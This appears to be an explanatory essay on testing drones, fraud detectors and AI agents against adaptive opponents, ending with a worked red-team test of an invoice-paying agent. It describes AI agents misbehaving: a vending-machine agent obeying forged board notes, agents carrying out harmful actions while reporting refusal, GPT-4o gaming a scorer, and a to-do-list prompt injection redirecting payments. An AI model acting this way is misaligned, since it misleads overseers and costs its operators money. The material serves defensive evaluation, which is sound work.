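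Both armies also found a way to avoid radio jamming without AI. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, which radio jamming cannot reach. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both sides turned to these drones while automatic guidance was still unreliable. They were simple enough to build in large numbers and gave a human pilot precise control to the end of the flight. Comparing AI guidance only with ordinary radio drones therefore leaves out a serious competitor.

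Decoys are meant to make the AI misidentify what it sees. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery, and CSIS lists them among the main difficulties for automatic target recognition, although it also reports in its summary that AI can detect some of them. Engineers keep retraining their models on new images from the front. Decoys are less of a problem for simpler guidance in which a human picks the target, although the enemy can still succeed by fooling that person.

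Armies hang nets over supply roads to stop drones physically, however well the AI steers. RSIS cites reports of drones flying in through holes and entrances to attack the vehicles underneath. The longer range of newer drones also helps them avoid nets, because covering every road within 200 kilometres of the front would be extremely expensive. Some of these newer drones drop mines, which can close a road without hitting anything on it.

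An opponent can also attack the people who operate the drones. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, report that Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian drone operators and electronic-warfare equipment. As long as each drone needs an operator to launch it and pick the target, improving the last kilometre of its flight does not protect that operator. A test that scored only hits on targets would not reveal this weakness.

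Armies have also built drones to destroy other drones. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, published in July 2026, describes AI-guided Ukrainian interceptors that chase the propeller-driven Geran drones Russia sends against cities. It proposes judging the interceptors by what Russia did next rather than by their makers' claims. Interceptors defended Kyiv well, and in the months before the article Russia attacked the city with jet-powered Gerans. A jet engine costs roughly ten times as much as the ordinary one and at least doubles the drone's speed, so the interceptors have trouble catching it.

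Russia's switch to faster drones with expensive engines is useful evidence that the interceptors were working, because Russia had no reason to pay for those engines if the cheap drones were getting through. It doesn't show how many drones the interceptors had been shooting down, and Russia may have had other reasons for wanting faster ones. The switch also means the interceptors' earlier success rate, whatever it was, no longer applies to attacks on Kyiv. The defence still gained, since each attack now costs Russia more.

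### How fast the rules change

Soldiers on both sides say that everything in the drone war changes every few months, Meduza reports. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave similar figures earlier in the war, according to Online.UA. He said a radio lasted about three months before someone had to reprogram or replace it, and a new weapon was most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. These are all estimates rather than measurements, and some weapons clearly stay effective longer. The GBU-39 was still hitting its targets after several months.

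Ukrainian developers have organised their work around this pace. According to CSIS, they use small models that run on cheap chips and that they can retrain quickly on a modest number of new images. Bondar told Breaking Defense that they often tailor the training data to one sector of the front and one type of drone. Such a model may do worse than a larger one on a broad test, but its makers can replace it before the enemy's response does much harm.

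The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting opponents who did little jamming. The drone met those requirements, but it used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming made it unreliable in 2022. Skydio's staff told CSIS that they visited Ukraine more than 30 times over the next two years to develop a replacement that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

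Formal testing can take longer than an enemy needs to develop a countermeasure. The Army finished firing Excalibur shells at Yuma in February 2014, and DOT&E published its full report in June. At the pace Patt describes, an enemy would make a new radio obsolete in less time than passed between those tests and the report.

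## Fraud: company records, field experiments and simulated fraudsters

A payment company can change its fraud detector overnight, much faster than an army can replace a radio. It takes longer to find out whether the change worked, because the company may not know for months which of the payments it approved were fraudulent.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical card-fraud detector. The detector combines the details of a payment, such as its amount and the merchant's country, with summaries of the recent history of the card and the shop's payment terminal. These summaries let it notice when a card normally used for groceries pays for three televisions. Hand-written rules and a machine-learning model both check each payment, and human investigators look at only the most suspicious ones.

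The company trains the model on past payments with known outcomes, then tests it on others held back from training. Recall is the share of frauds that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that turn out to be fraud. One of Lunghi and colleagues' detectors had a recall of 82 percent and a precision of 95 percent on simulated payments, half of which were fraudulent.

Real fraud is much rarer, which lowers the detector's precision even if fraudsters do nothing new. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, the same detector would catch 82 of the 100 frauds in 100,000 payments but also raise about 4,300 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real. A company would have to set a stricter threshold and would then miss more fraud.

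### Why the score goes out of date

Even a score from a realistic mix of payments reflects performance against past fraud, partly because it takes time to confirm which payments were fraudulent. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) reports that in money-laundering cases, confirming that a transfer was illegal typically takes weeks to months. Until then, transfers that use the newest tricks are either missing from the training data or labelled as honest.

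Blocking a payment also hides what would have happened if it had gone through. If an honest customer gives up and pays another way, the company may never learn of its mistake. Ni and colleagues point out that freezing an account stops the later transfers that might have exposed the rest of a laundering network. The records a company uses to test its next detector therefore depend on what the previous one let through.

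Finally, fraudsters react to detection. If a bank blocks large purchases on stolen cards, thieves may make several small ones. This reaction differs from ordinary concept drift, such as honest customers buying more at Christmas or taking up a new payment app. Both kinds of change make an old detector less accurate, and retraining may restore its accuracy for a while. But only fraudsters study the retrained detector and change their methods to get past it.

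Training the detector on older payments and testing it on newer ones shows how much accuracy it loses as its training data ages. A random split would hide this loss by putting payments from the same weeks in both sets. But splitting by time can't separate drift from evasion, because the newer payments contain both.

A simulation can run the same days with and without adaptation, which separates its effect from that of passing time. Ni and colleagues trained detectors on eight days of artificial bank transfers and tested them on the next two. Their score summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect result. When the launderers didn't adapt, the score was 0.474 on the ninth day and 0.469 on the tenth. When they adapted to a fixed threshold, it was 0.413 and 0.401, and a real bank would see only these two scores. Adaptation lowered the score by an average of 13.7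 percent, while the extra day alone lowered it by about 1 percent.

### Amazon's FraudFox

Amazon uses a system called FraudFox that tries to keep up with both kinds of change. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes how it combines the risk scores that several fraud indicators give an order. The system multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of fraud. Once the true outcome is known, it corrects the weights. For example, if it gave a fraudulent order a 20 percent chance of being fraud, it increases the weights of the indicators that flagged the order. A forgetting rule can make recent orders count for more than old ones.

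The system then decides whether to let an order pass or send it to an investigator. It lets the order pass if the probability of fraud is below

(c + f + m × v) / (v × (m + d) + f)

Here v is the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price that Amazon loses when it misses a fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. With a margin of 10 percent, a loss of 90 percent, a $5 investigation and a $20 annoyance cost, Amazon would investigate an order for a $500 pair of shoes if the probability of fraud reached 14 percent. For a $50 pair, the threshold would be 43 percent.

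Fraudsters who probe the system can find roughly where this line runs and keep their orders just below it. FraudFox therefore gives more weight to confirmed outcomes near the line. An order at distance D from it gets the weight

β × e^(−αD)

where β sets the weight of an order right on the line and α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. An innocent change in shopping habits has no particular reason to produce a cluster just below the line, so such a cluster might also help Amazon tell evasion from drift. It wouldn't be proof, because any fraud that the system let pass must lie somewhere below the line.

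Butler and colleagues report that, after the launch, losses from missed fraud were visibly lower with FraudFox than without it. Their chart gives no amounts, and they don't explain how they estimated the losses without it. They describe no control group, such as a random share of orders that the old system still handled. If they applied the old weights to the same orders, the comparison would leave out how fraudsters would have behaved against the old system. The chart also covers only one part of Amazon's fraud prevention and doesn't show whether the number of honest customers investigated rose.

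The researchers also tested FraudFox on artificial data with two indicators, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which swapped roles partway through. FraudFox recovered from the swap, and did so faster with the forgetting rule, while a model with fixed weights never recovered. The test shows that the method can cope with a sudden change, but it included no opponent who was trying to fool FraudFox or who would change tactics again once it recovered.

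### Fraud that moves elsewhere

A defence can work as designed and still save less money than its own figures suggest. Bank cards used to carry their details only on a magnetic stripe, which thieves could copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied stripe is useless at a terminal that requires the chip. But online shops don't read the chip, so a thief can still pay there by typing in stolen card details.

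When Britain introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, card fraud in British shops fell, while fraud by phone, post and internet rose. The United States saw a similar shift after it adopted chips a decade later. Criminals can also persuade a card's owner to transfer the money. The owner then uses their own phone and password, so a detector that looks for stolen ones will find little.

Suppose chips cut fraud in shops from $100 million to $20 million a year, while online fraud rises from $50 million to $110 million. A test of the chip in shops would show an 80 percent reduction, but total losses would fall by only 13 percent. Thieves moving online might not account for all of the online increase, because people were also shopping online more. The chip would still be worth having if it cost less than the $20 million it saved, or if online fraud would have risen anyway.

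Ni and colleagues' theory includes a similar escape route for launderers, who can send money through banks that don't share information with the others. In their formula, the share of illegal money that takes this route is

p / (p + r)

where p is the extra chance of detection when both banks share information, and r is the cost of the detour. If p is 0.3 and r is 0.1, three-quarters of the money takes the detour. The formula is a theoretical prediction, without an estimate of what detours really cost, and the launderers in the two-day simulation could not use them.

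### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi that gave people a reason to fool a model and measured what they did. None of the evidence above comes from such an experiment. Lenders in Kenya already used phone records to decide whom to lend to, and borrowers had learned to game these decisions. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to an app's predictions about them, such as that they had a high income.

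The app recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, such as how many calls they made. The researchers trained an ordinary model on data from weeks when participants had no reason to change their habits. In other weeks, they offered rewards for particular changes, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This let them measure how hard each habit was to fake, which theorists of strategic classification usually have to assume.

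In their model, a person who normally sends x₀ texts a week and changes the number to x receives

b × x − ½ × k × (x − x₀)²

where b is the reward per text and k measures how costly it is to change the habit. The best choice is x = x₀ + b/k. For a typical participant, k was about 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, in cents. The ordinary model for income paid 0.625 cents per call and deducted 0.395 cents per text. A participant who understood this should have made only one extra call but sent 11 fewer texts.

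The researchers then trained a second model that accounted for these responses. It cut the deduction per text to 0.107 cents, enough to remove about three texts, and moved some weight to evening texts, which were harder to change. The reward for calls barely changed. The researchers limited each model to three habits at a time so that people could understand the rules on a phone screen.

In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly chose which of the two models scored each person, and whether that person saw the scoring rule or only what the app was trying to guess. People who saw the rule also got a calculator to work out their payment.

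The table shows each model's typical error, which is the difference between what it paid people and what they should have received. The figures combine income with several other targets, including intelligence and marital status.

| Situation | Ordinary model | Model that expects manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing habits | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, with the rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
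| Reward, with the rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the rule raised the ordinary model's error by 23 percent. The second model's error under a disclosed rule was 9.3 percent above the ordinary model's error under a secret rule. Anticipating manipulation therefore removed 59 percent of the increase in error caused by disclosure. A difference as large as the 51 cents between the two models under disclosed rules would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021).

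The ordinary model performed slightly better on the unmanipulated data. A company that used a conventional test to choose between the two models would therefore have picked the one that did worse once people knew the rule. This is unusually direct evidence that a fixed-rule score can mislead, because random assignment rules out most other explanations for the difference.

The effect was less clear for single targets. For income alone, the second model's advantage under disclosure was 19 cents, which could easily be due to chance. Phone use predicted income and intelligence only weakly, explaining about 3 percent of the variation between people, so neither model had much accuracy to lose, and a more accurate model might lose more.

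Keeping the rule secret worked well in this experiment. People who knew only the target often changed their habits in the wrong direction, and the ordinary model's error rose only slightly. But each challenge lasted a week, and nobody could make a living from the challenges. Björkegren and colleagues describe a fraudster who spent several months studying a phone-based lender with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

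People also game official rules when more is at stake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, cites a study of a Colombian welfare programme. After local officials learned the eligibility formula, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

Companies commonly rely on secrecy and regular retraining instead of anticipating manipulation. In one of the team's simulations, the retrained model looked accurate on its training data each time, then failed when people responded to it. After a thousand rounds, it was still switching between two bad rules. The researchers had chosen the settings to show how much harm manipulation can do. In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the second model after about four rounds. Further rounds made it slightly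 worse at predicting income and considerably worse at predicting intelligence.

### Simulated fraudsters

Researchers can't ask participants to steal from a bank, so they simulate the thieves. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues trained a program to make fraudulent card payments by trial and error. The program chooses details such as the amount, submits the payment and receives only the detector's decision to accept or reject it. It has no information about how the detector works, and in the harder versions it has no access to the card's or the terminal's history. It also gets no practice attempts, because a real thief couldn't practise on a bank without risking a stolen card.

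The researchers compared this program with a simpler fraudster that copies the statistical pattern of honest payments. The table shows the share of payments that got through in the simulated data. A random forest is a model that combines many decision trees.

| Detector | What the fraudster controls | Copying honest payments | Learning program, first 300 attempts | Learning program, all 4,000 attempts |
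|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Everything | 86% | 15% | 75% |
| Random forest | Payment details only | 26% | 24% | 28% |
| Neural network | Everything | 90% | 72% | 89% |
| Neural network | Payment details only | 33% | 80% | 97% |

In an ordinary test, the two detectors performed almost identically. Both had a precision of 95 percent, and they caught 82 and 81 percent of the frauds. But when the learning program controlled only the payment details, it got 97 percent of its payments past the neural network and only 28 percent past the random forest. A bank could not have predicted this difference from the ordinary test scores.

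The random forest did worse on data from real European card payments, where the learning program got 64 percent of its payments past the forest even when the program controlled only a quarter of the features. Copying sometimes worked better than learning, mostly when the fraudster controlled all the features, but it required a sample of honest payments, which the learning program didn't need.

Several assumptions favour the simulated thief. The detector stayed the same through 4,000 attempts, while a bank would retrain it or notice the pattern. Each payment came with a fresh card, so the thief's earlier purchases never made the next one look suspicious. Even with full control, the thief failed in about 255 of its first 300 attempts against the random forest, and it would have lost a card each time. The simulation also counted any accepted payment as a success, whatever its value, so a thief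 that learned to buy only cheap items would have scored well.

The publisher of the real payment data had replaced most of the original features with mathematical combinations to protect privacy, and the researchers chose at random which ones the fraudster could set. A real thief could not adjust those combinations directly, so the experiment is better evidence that similar detectors can differ in robustness than of how often real frauds would succeed.

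After each round of account freezes, the simulated launderers in Ni and colleagues' study worked out the lowest risk score that had led to a freeze. They could then split their transfers into smaller ones or make them less often, and the model charged them for doing so. Against a fixed threshold, they divided the size of their transfers by 2.3 and cut the frequency to 65 percent of the original.

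Ni and colleagues also tested a scheme that rewards banks for early, accurate warnings. Under its strongest version, the launderers divided transfers by only 1.2, and the detection score fell by 1.2 percent instead of 13.7 percent. The researchers attribute this to early action against suspicious transfers, which leaves too little time for evasion to be worthwhile. But they chose the cost of evasion themselves, whereas the Kenyan team had measured it, and real launderers have more options than the two in the simulation. They present the figures only as an illustration of their theory.

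### Whether real attackers are this good

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that research on attacking machine learning has drifted away from what criminals do. Researchers often calculate how to alter an input so that a model gives the wrong output, while criminals tend to use simple tricks that require no knowledge of the model. Criminals also care about the whole system, not only the model.

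Lunghi and colleagues note that most thieves seem to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card, although matching those habits would make them harder to detect. The researchers also criticise earlier studies for assuming that the thief had put malicious software on the victim's device to read past transactions, which is much harder than stealing a card. A detector that fails against such an attacker may still stop most of the fraud a bank sees.

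The argument is less reassuring about the future. The Kenyan participants were ordinary phone users, many of them fairly new to smartphones, and they raised the ordinary model's error by 23 percent once somebody showed them the rule. They needed no technical skill, only the right information. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards worked out the lender's rule himself with patience and cheap equipment, and one such person can also sell or publish what they learn.

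Real attackers also have some options that simulated ones lack. The program in *FRAUD-RLA* can only submit card payments, so it has to beat the detector. A thief with less technical ability can phone the cardholder and pretend to be the bank.

### AI shopkeepers

Attacking through conversation also takes little effort, and AI agents that deal with customers are exposed to it all day. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending business and is scored on the money it ends up with. In the original version, published in early 2025, the best model earned more on average than the one person who tried it. The simulated customers bought according to a formula based on factors such as price and weather, and they didn't haggle or lie.

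In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a real vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. They named the shopkeeper Claudius. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit and avoid letting its balance fall below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers.

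Claudius was good at some of the work, such as finding suppliers for unusual requests. But it lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The customers had asked for things that no customer in the simulation could ask for, without changing Claudius's software or prices themselves.

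In the second phase, Anthropic switched to the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers and opened machines in New York and London. The business became profitable, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so it's unclear from the results how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better tools. Anthropic wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide.

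Journalists at the Wall Street Journal demonstrated that gap with a machine in their newsroom. By then, another AI agent, Seymour, was supervising Claudius to keep the business in order. One reporter showed Claudius a fake document that described the business as a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the newspaper's staff. She added forged notes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's authority and temporarily stopped all sales for profit. Claudius gave in, and the newsroom machine lost money.

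An AI shopkeeper that had learned to refuse discounts could still have fallen for this, because the reporter changed its beliefs about its job and who could give it orders, rather than asking for a discount. OpenAI's GPT-Red, the attack program that got an office vending machine to cut its prices, shows that an AI can run such attacks too. The newsroom losses show how the same kind of business did when its customers were trying to ruin it. They don't cancel out Anthropic's profits, since most people who use a vending machine just want a snack.

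## How to test systems that will face adaptive opponents

To find out in advance whether the newsroom's AI shopkeeper would obey forged board notes, somebody would have had to forge some and try. A useful test gives attackers that kind of freedom and still produces a result that a buyer can interpret. It has eight steps:

1. State the claim that the test will check, and the threat model.
2. List what the opponent can alter and what each alteration costs.
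3. Freeze the system, then let attackers who didn't build it optimise against it.
4. Include human attackers, and keep some attackers' work out of the system's training.
5. Introduce rule changes that the builders haven't seen.
6. Report the attackers' success as a curve against their budget.
7. Publish the opponent, the scoring and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).
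8. Set an expiry date, and retest after deployment.

### Deciding what to test

A test starts with a specific claim, because testers can't refute a vague one. Almost any result would be consistent with "the agent resists prompt injection." A testable version might be that a stranger who can email the agent and spends less than $1,000 will get it to forward a confidential file in fewer than 5 percent of attempts.

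Testers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, or they will be tempted to change the definition after seeing the results. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives this advice to red teams, the groups that play the attacker in a test. It also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Otherwise a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

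Testers can start their threat model from a draft checklist that the US standards agency, NIST (2026), published in November. It sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. The draft is open for comment until December 18.

The list of what an opponent can alter should cover more than the AI model. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a DARPA programme on attacking military AI, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data used to build the system, and the links that carry information to it.

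Estimating the effort each alteration takes helps testers decide what to try first, since opponents will usually prefer whatever is easy and works. The easiest attack isn't always the most effective, though. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked AI agents in simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. They succeeded more often when they planted text in an agent's tools or saved instructions than when they planted it in material such as emails. Tampering with a tool usually takes more work than sending an email, but a test that used only emails would have missed the attacks that succeeded more often.

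### Choosing the attackers

If engineers repair a system during the test, the test measures a series of systems instead of one, as happened with the X-62A. The builders should therefore freeze everything they control, including the model, its instructions, its filters and its permissions. The people who work alongside the system should be free to react as they normally would, because a real opponent will have to deal with them too.

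Outsiders should attack the defence, because its builders tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. This helps explain why so many defences failed when Nasr and colleagues retested them. OpenAI reports, for example, that CAISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's agents by chaining several exploits, using methods from both traditional cybersecurity and machine learning.

Human attackers are expensive, but they often find attacks on language models that programs miss. Automated attackers are still useful because they are cheap and other people can rerun them. However, a commercial AI model may be a poor stand-in for a criminal, because its safeguards can make it refuse to attack, which makes the target look secure. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports how several models did on 39 hacking challenges, each run three times. Claude Fable 5 refused all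 117 runs and scored zero, so a tester who used it as the attacker and looked only at the score would have concluded that every target was safe. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91 percent and solved 9 percent. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, refused none and solved 86 percent.

Builders will train their system on any attacks they see. This is sensible, but it makes those attacks useless for measuring security, as KataGo's defenders found each time somebody trained a new attacker. Testers should hold back all the attacks from some teams, rather than some of the attacks from each team, because a team's next attack will probably resemble its last.

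Secrecy also leaves the system's users exposed to any weakness the builders don't know about. A reasonable compromise is to keep the held-back team's attacks secret until the test ends, then give them to the builders and recruit a different team for the next test. After Gray Swan's contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and shared the full collection with the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked against Alibaba's Qwen but not against any of the closed commercial models.

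The most common objection to this kind of testing is its cost. Chen and colleagues' platform took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in fees for AI models. At an assumed $100 an hour, the labour would come to $1.6 million. But that work produced more than 50 simulated services and 6,682 tasks, which other testers can reuse. Gray Swan's contest cost about 15 cents per attempt in prizes, not counting staff and computing. The full procedure still isn't worthwhile for every system. An agent that can send money probably needs a team of professionals trying to defraud it, but one that can only recommend shoes doesn't.

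### Changing the rules in secret

The rule changes have to be secret, as they were in the Monopoly tests, and a separate team should write them. The team can draw some changes at random, to estimate how the system copes with ordinary change, and choose others because they look harmful. It should report results for the two groups separately, because a combined average wouldn't measure how the system handles either ordinary change or a determined opponent.

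For a system already in use, the useful changes to test are often ordinary ones, such as a supplier changing its name, a manager going on leave, or a software update giving the agent a new tool. An attacker can wait for such a change or fake one, as the reporter did when she forged the board notes. Testers should also record how long the system and its operators take to recover from each change, because an opponent's profit depends on that time.

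Testers can't write down rule changes they haven't imagined, but they can partly make up for this by giving the attackers some time without instructions and agreeing that anything that would be a loss in real life counts as one in the test. They must then let the result stand even if it disrupts the rest of the schedule, which the organisers of Millennium Challenge didn't do.

### How many attempts are enough

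Suppose attackers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest p that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.0099. Testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 percent. A handy approximation for n failures in a row is 3/n, so a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts.

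The limit applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. If the 300 attempts were rewordings of one trick, they provide strong evidence about that trick but hardly any about other tricks. And an adaptive opponent doesn't draw attacks at random from the tester's list. NIST argues in its report AI 800-3 that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their numbers. In a security test, this would at least make explicit the assumption that the attempts are independent.

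Even a real 1 percent can be too much. The probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. A system can therefore withstand 300 test attempts in a row and still be more likely than not to fail within the next 100. To keep that chance to 5 percent, the chance of success per attempt would have to be about 0.05 percent, and testers would need to see about 5,800 attempts in a row fail to show this with 95 percent confidence.

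Attempts to attack real systems are rarely so uniform. CAISI tried five attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The attacks ranged from getting the agent to send a harmless email to making it steal files and demand a ransom. They worked 57 percent of the time on average, and the average rose to 80 percent when CAISI repeated each attack 25 times.

If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, 25 failures in a row would happen less than once in a billion times, and the average would have reached almost 100 percent. The average stopped at 80 percent because the tasks differed in difficulty. Suppose an attack works 71 percent of the time on each of four tasks and never on a fifth. The average for a single attempt is 57 percent. After 25 attempts, the attack has almost certainly worked on the four easier tasks but not on the fifth, so the average is 80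 percent. CAISI's tasks didn't divide so neatly, but some attacks worked far more often than average and others far less.

Repeating an attack helps only if it has some chance of working. CAISI reran the same attacks each time, but an adaptive attacker would rewrite the ones that failed and might succeed on the hard tasks too. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results task by task. Task-by-task results also distinguish a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email from one that hands over the user's files.

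Plotting success rate against spending shows how much an attacker's budget matters. Kassianik and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76 percent of the hacking challenges for 80 cents or less each, and 86 percent for up to $2.10 each. More money hardly helped the same model investigate records of past break-ins, a defensive task. Raising its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. If the curve is still rising at the highest budget tested, an attacker with more money will probably do better. A curve that has flattened is more reassuring, though an attacker with a new idea could still raise the success rate.

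A curve of results against attacker budget also answers much of the complaint that test attackers are unrealistically strong, because a buyer who expects only casual fraudsters can read off the result for a small budget. Testers should draw separate curves for attackers with different knowledge or access, since spending more on guessing passwords is not quite equivalent to having a stolen one.

### Scoring and publication

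Testers should score what happened rather than what the system reported. Chen and colleagues use scoring programs that check the simulated service itself, for example to see whether a payment went through. They found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then wrote a message refusing to do it. Anyone who read only the final message would have counted those cases as successful resistance.

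Someone also has to read the test records. In one CAISI test, an AI attacker had to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program gave full credit. This didn't show that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw, but for the server's owner it was still a successful attack. Whether the test should count it depends on the claim being tested, which is another reason to write the claim first.

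Other researchers need the opponent, the seeds and the scoring code to repeat a test or compare systems, as the CAGE 4 audit showed. Publishing the text of successful attacks is riskier because criminals could use it. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment without most of the attacks and offered to run the full set for others.

Results from adaptive tests are hard to compare over time because attackers improve. If the attack success rate rises from 5 percent one year to 8 percent the next, the system may have got worse or the attackers may have got better. Rerunning old attacks helps. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their contest on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't taken part, 16 percent worked, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some of those attacks had been collected because they worked on the older model, so the comparison favored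 the newer one. A fairer method is to have the same new attackers work on both versions with the same budget.

### Expiry dates

An old result can mislead because the system has changed or because opponents have learned something since the test. A fraudster who can copy attacks that worked before starts far ahead of one who has to invent them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier public contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. About 3 percent succeeded. The organisers then made a fixed test from the contest's data, and its attacks worked nearly 100 percent of the time on every agent tested.

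Buyers also can't assume that a previous version's test results still apply, because an upgrade can make a system better in one respect and worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it lists. In long conversations, however, it handled requests about biological weapons better and requests about surveillance and influence operations worse.

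A test result should have an expiry date, but it should expire early if there is a new model, a new tool or permission, a newly published attack, or an unexplained loss. The date should depend on how fast opponents adapt. A result might stay valid for a few months for a drone or an AI agent, and longer for a system whose opponents have little to gain.

After deployment, operators can insert harmless test attacks into the system's normal work. They shouldn't rely only on counting known incidents, since the most successful frauds may go unnoticed.

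### A payment agent from start to finish

Suppose a building firm wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices and emails, compares them with the firm's orders and pays bills of up to $10,000. A bookkeeper handles anything larger or doubtful. The vendor advertises that none of 300 known prompt injections worked on the agent.

The firm wants to know whether outsiders without a login can get the agent to pay money that the firm doesn't owe. Its claim is that they succeed in fewer than 5 percent of campaigns, where a campaign is up to 200 messages aimed at one payment. It then lists what a fraudster could alter:

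| What the fraudster alters | Cost to the fraudster | How the firm tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The text of an invoice or email | Almost nothing | In every campaign |
| The sender's address, by registering a similar one | $10 | In every campaign |
| What the bookkeeper believes, by phone | An hour's work | In every campaign |
| Messages from a real supplier, by breaking into its mailbox | $2,000 | In separate campaigns |
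| The bank's own software | Beyond most fraudsters | Not tested |

The firm freezes the agent and connects it to a copy of its payment system that moves no real money. The bookkeeper works as usual. The attackers are an automated program and six fraud investigators, two of whom have never worked with the vendor and will keep their attacks sealed until the end. They run 60 campaigns with their own email addresses and 60 from a supplier's mailbox:

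| Messages allowed per campaign | Success with own address | Success with a supplier's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 3% | 20% |
| 50 | 7% | 35% |
| 200 | 8% | 40% |

Five of the 60 campaigns from the attackers' own addresses succeeded. With so few campaigns, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 18 percent, so the firm can neither confirm nor reject its claim for this group. For campaigns from the supplier's mailbox, the plausible range is 28 to 53 percent, far above the limit, so the firm can reject its claim. The fraud would also be profitable, because a 40 percent chance of $10,000 is worth $4,000 on average, twice what it costs to break into the mailbox.

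Meanwhile, the test staff make three changes that the vendor doesn't know about. A supplier changes its name, a temporary worker replaces the bookkeeper, and the agent gets access to the office's shared to-do list. The first two make little difference. Once the agent has access to the list, attackers using their own addresses succeed in 18 of 60 campaigns, or 30 percent.

Their method resembles one that Chen and colleagues used on simulated Gmail, Google Docs and PayPal accounts. A calendar note contains a request for the agent to work through a to-do list. One item is to change the user's emergency contact to the attacker and another is to send a deposit to the emergency contact, though neither looks like theft by itself.

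The firm decides to keep the agent away from the to-do list and to make the bookkeeper phone a number already on file whenever a supplier's bank account changes. These measures create a new system, so the firm hires new attackers. The new attackers succeed from a supplier's mailbox in 3 of 60 campaigns, or 5 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 14 percent. An average campaign now earns $500 and still costs $2,000. The agent also pays fewer honest invoices without help, 910 of 1,000 instead of 940.

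The vendor reported a single figure, an attack success rate of 0 percent. The firm's report on the original agent gives 8 percent for outsiders with their own address, 40 percent for those with a supplier's mailbox, and 30 percent for outsiders after the to-do list arrived, each with its budget and margin of error. The vendor reported its result honestly, but its 300 failed attacks showed a success rate of at most about 1 percent only for attacks like those on its list.

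The report on the repaired agent expires after six months, or as soon as the vendor updates the model. Until then, the bookkeeper sends the agent two fake invoices a month. Twenty-four a year are too few to show that fake invoices rarely succeed, but they may reveal a sudden failure.

### Containing a realistic test

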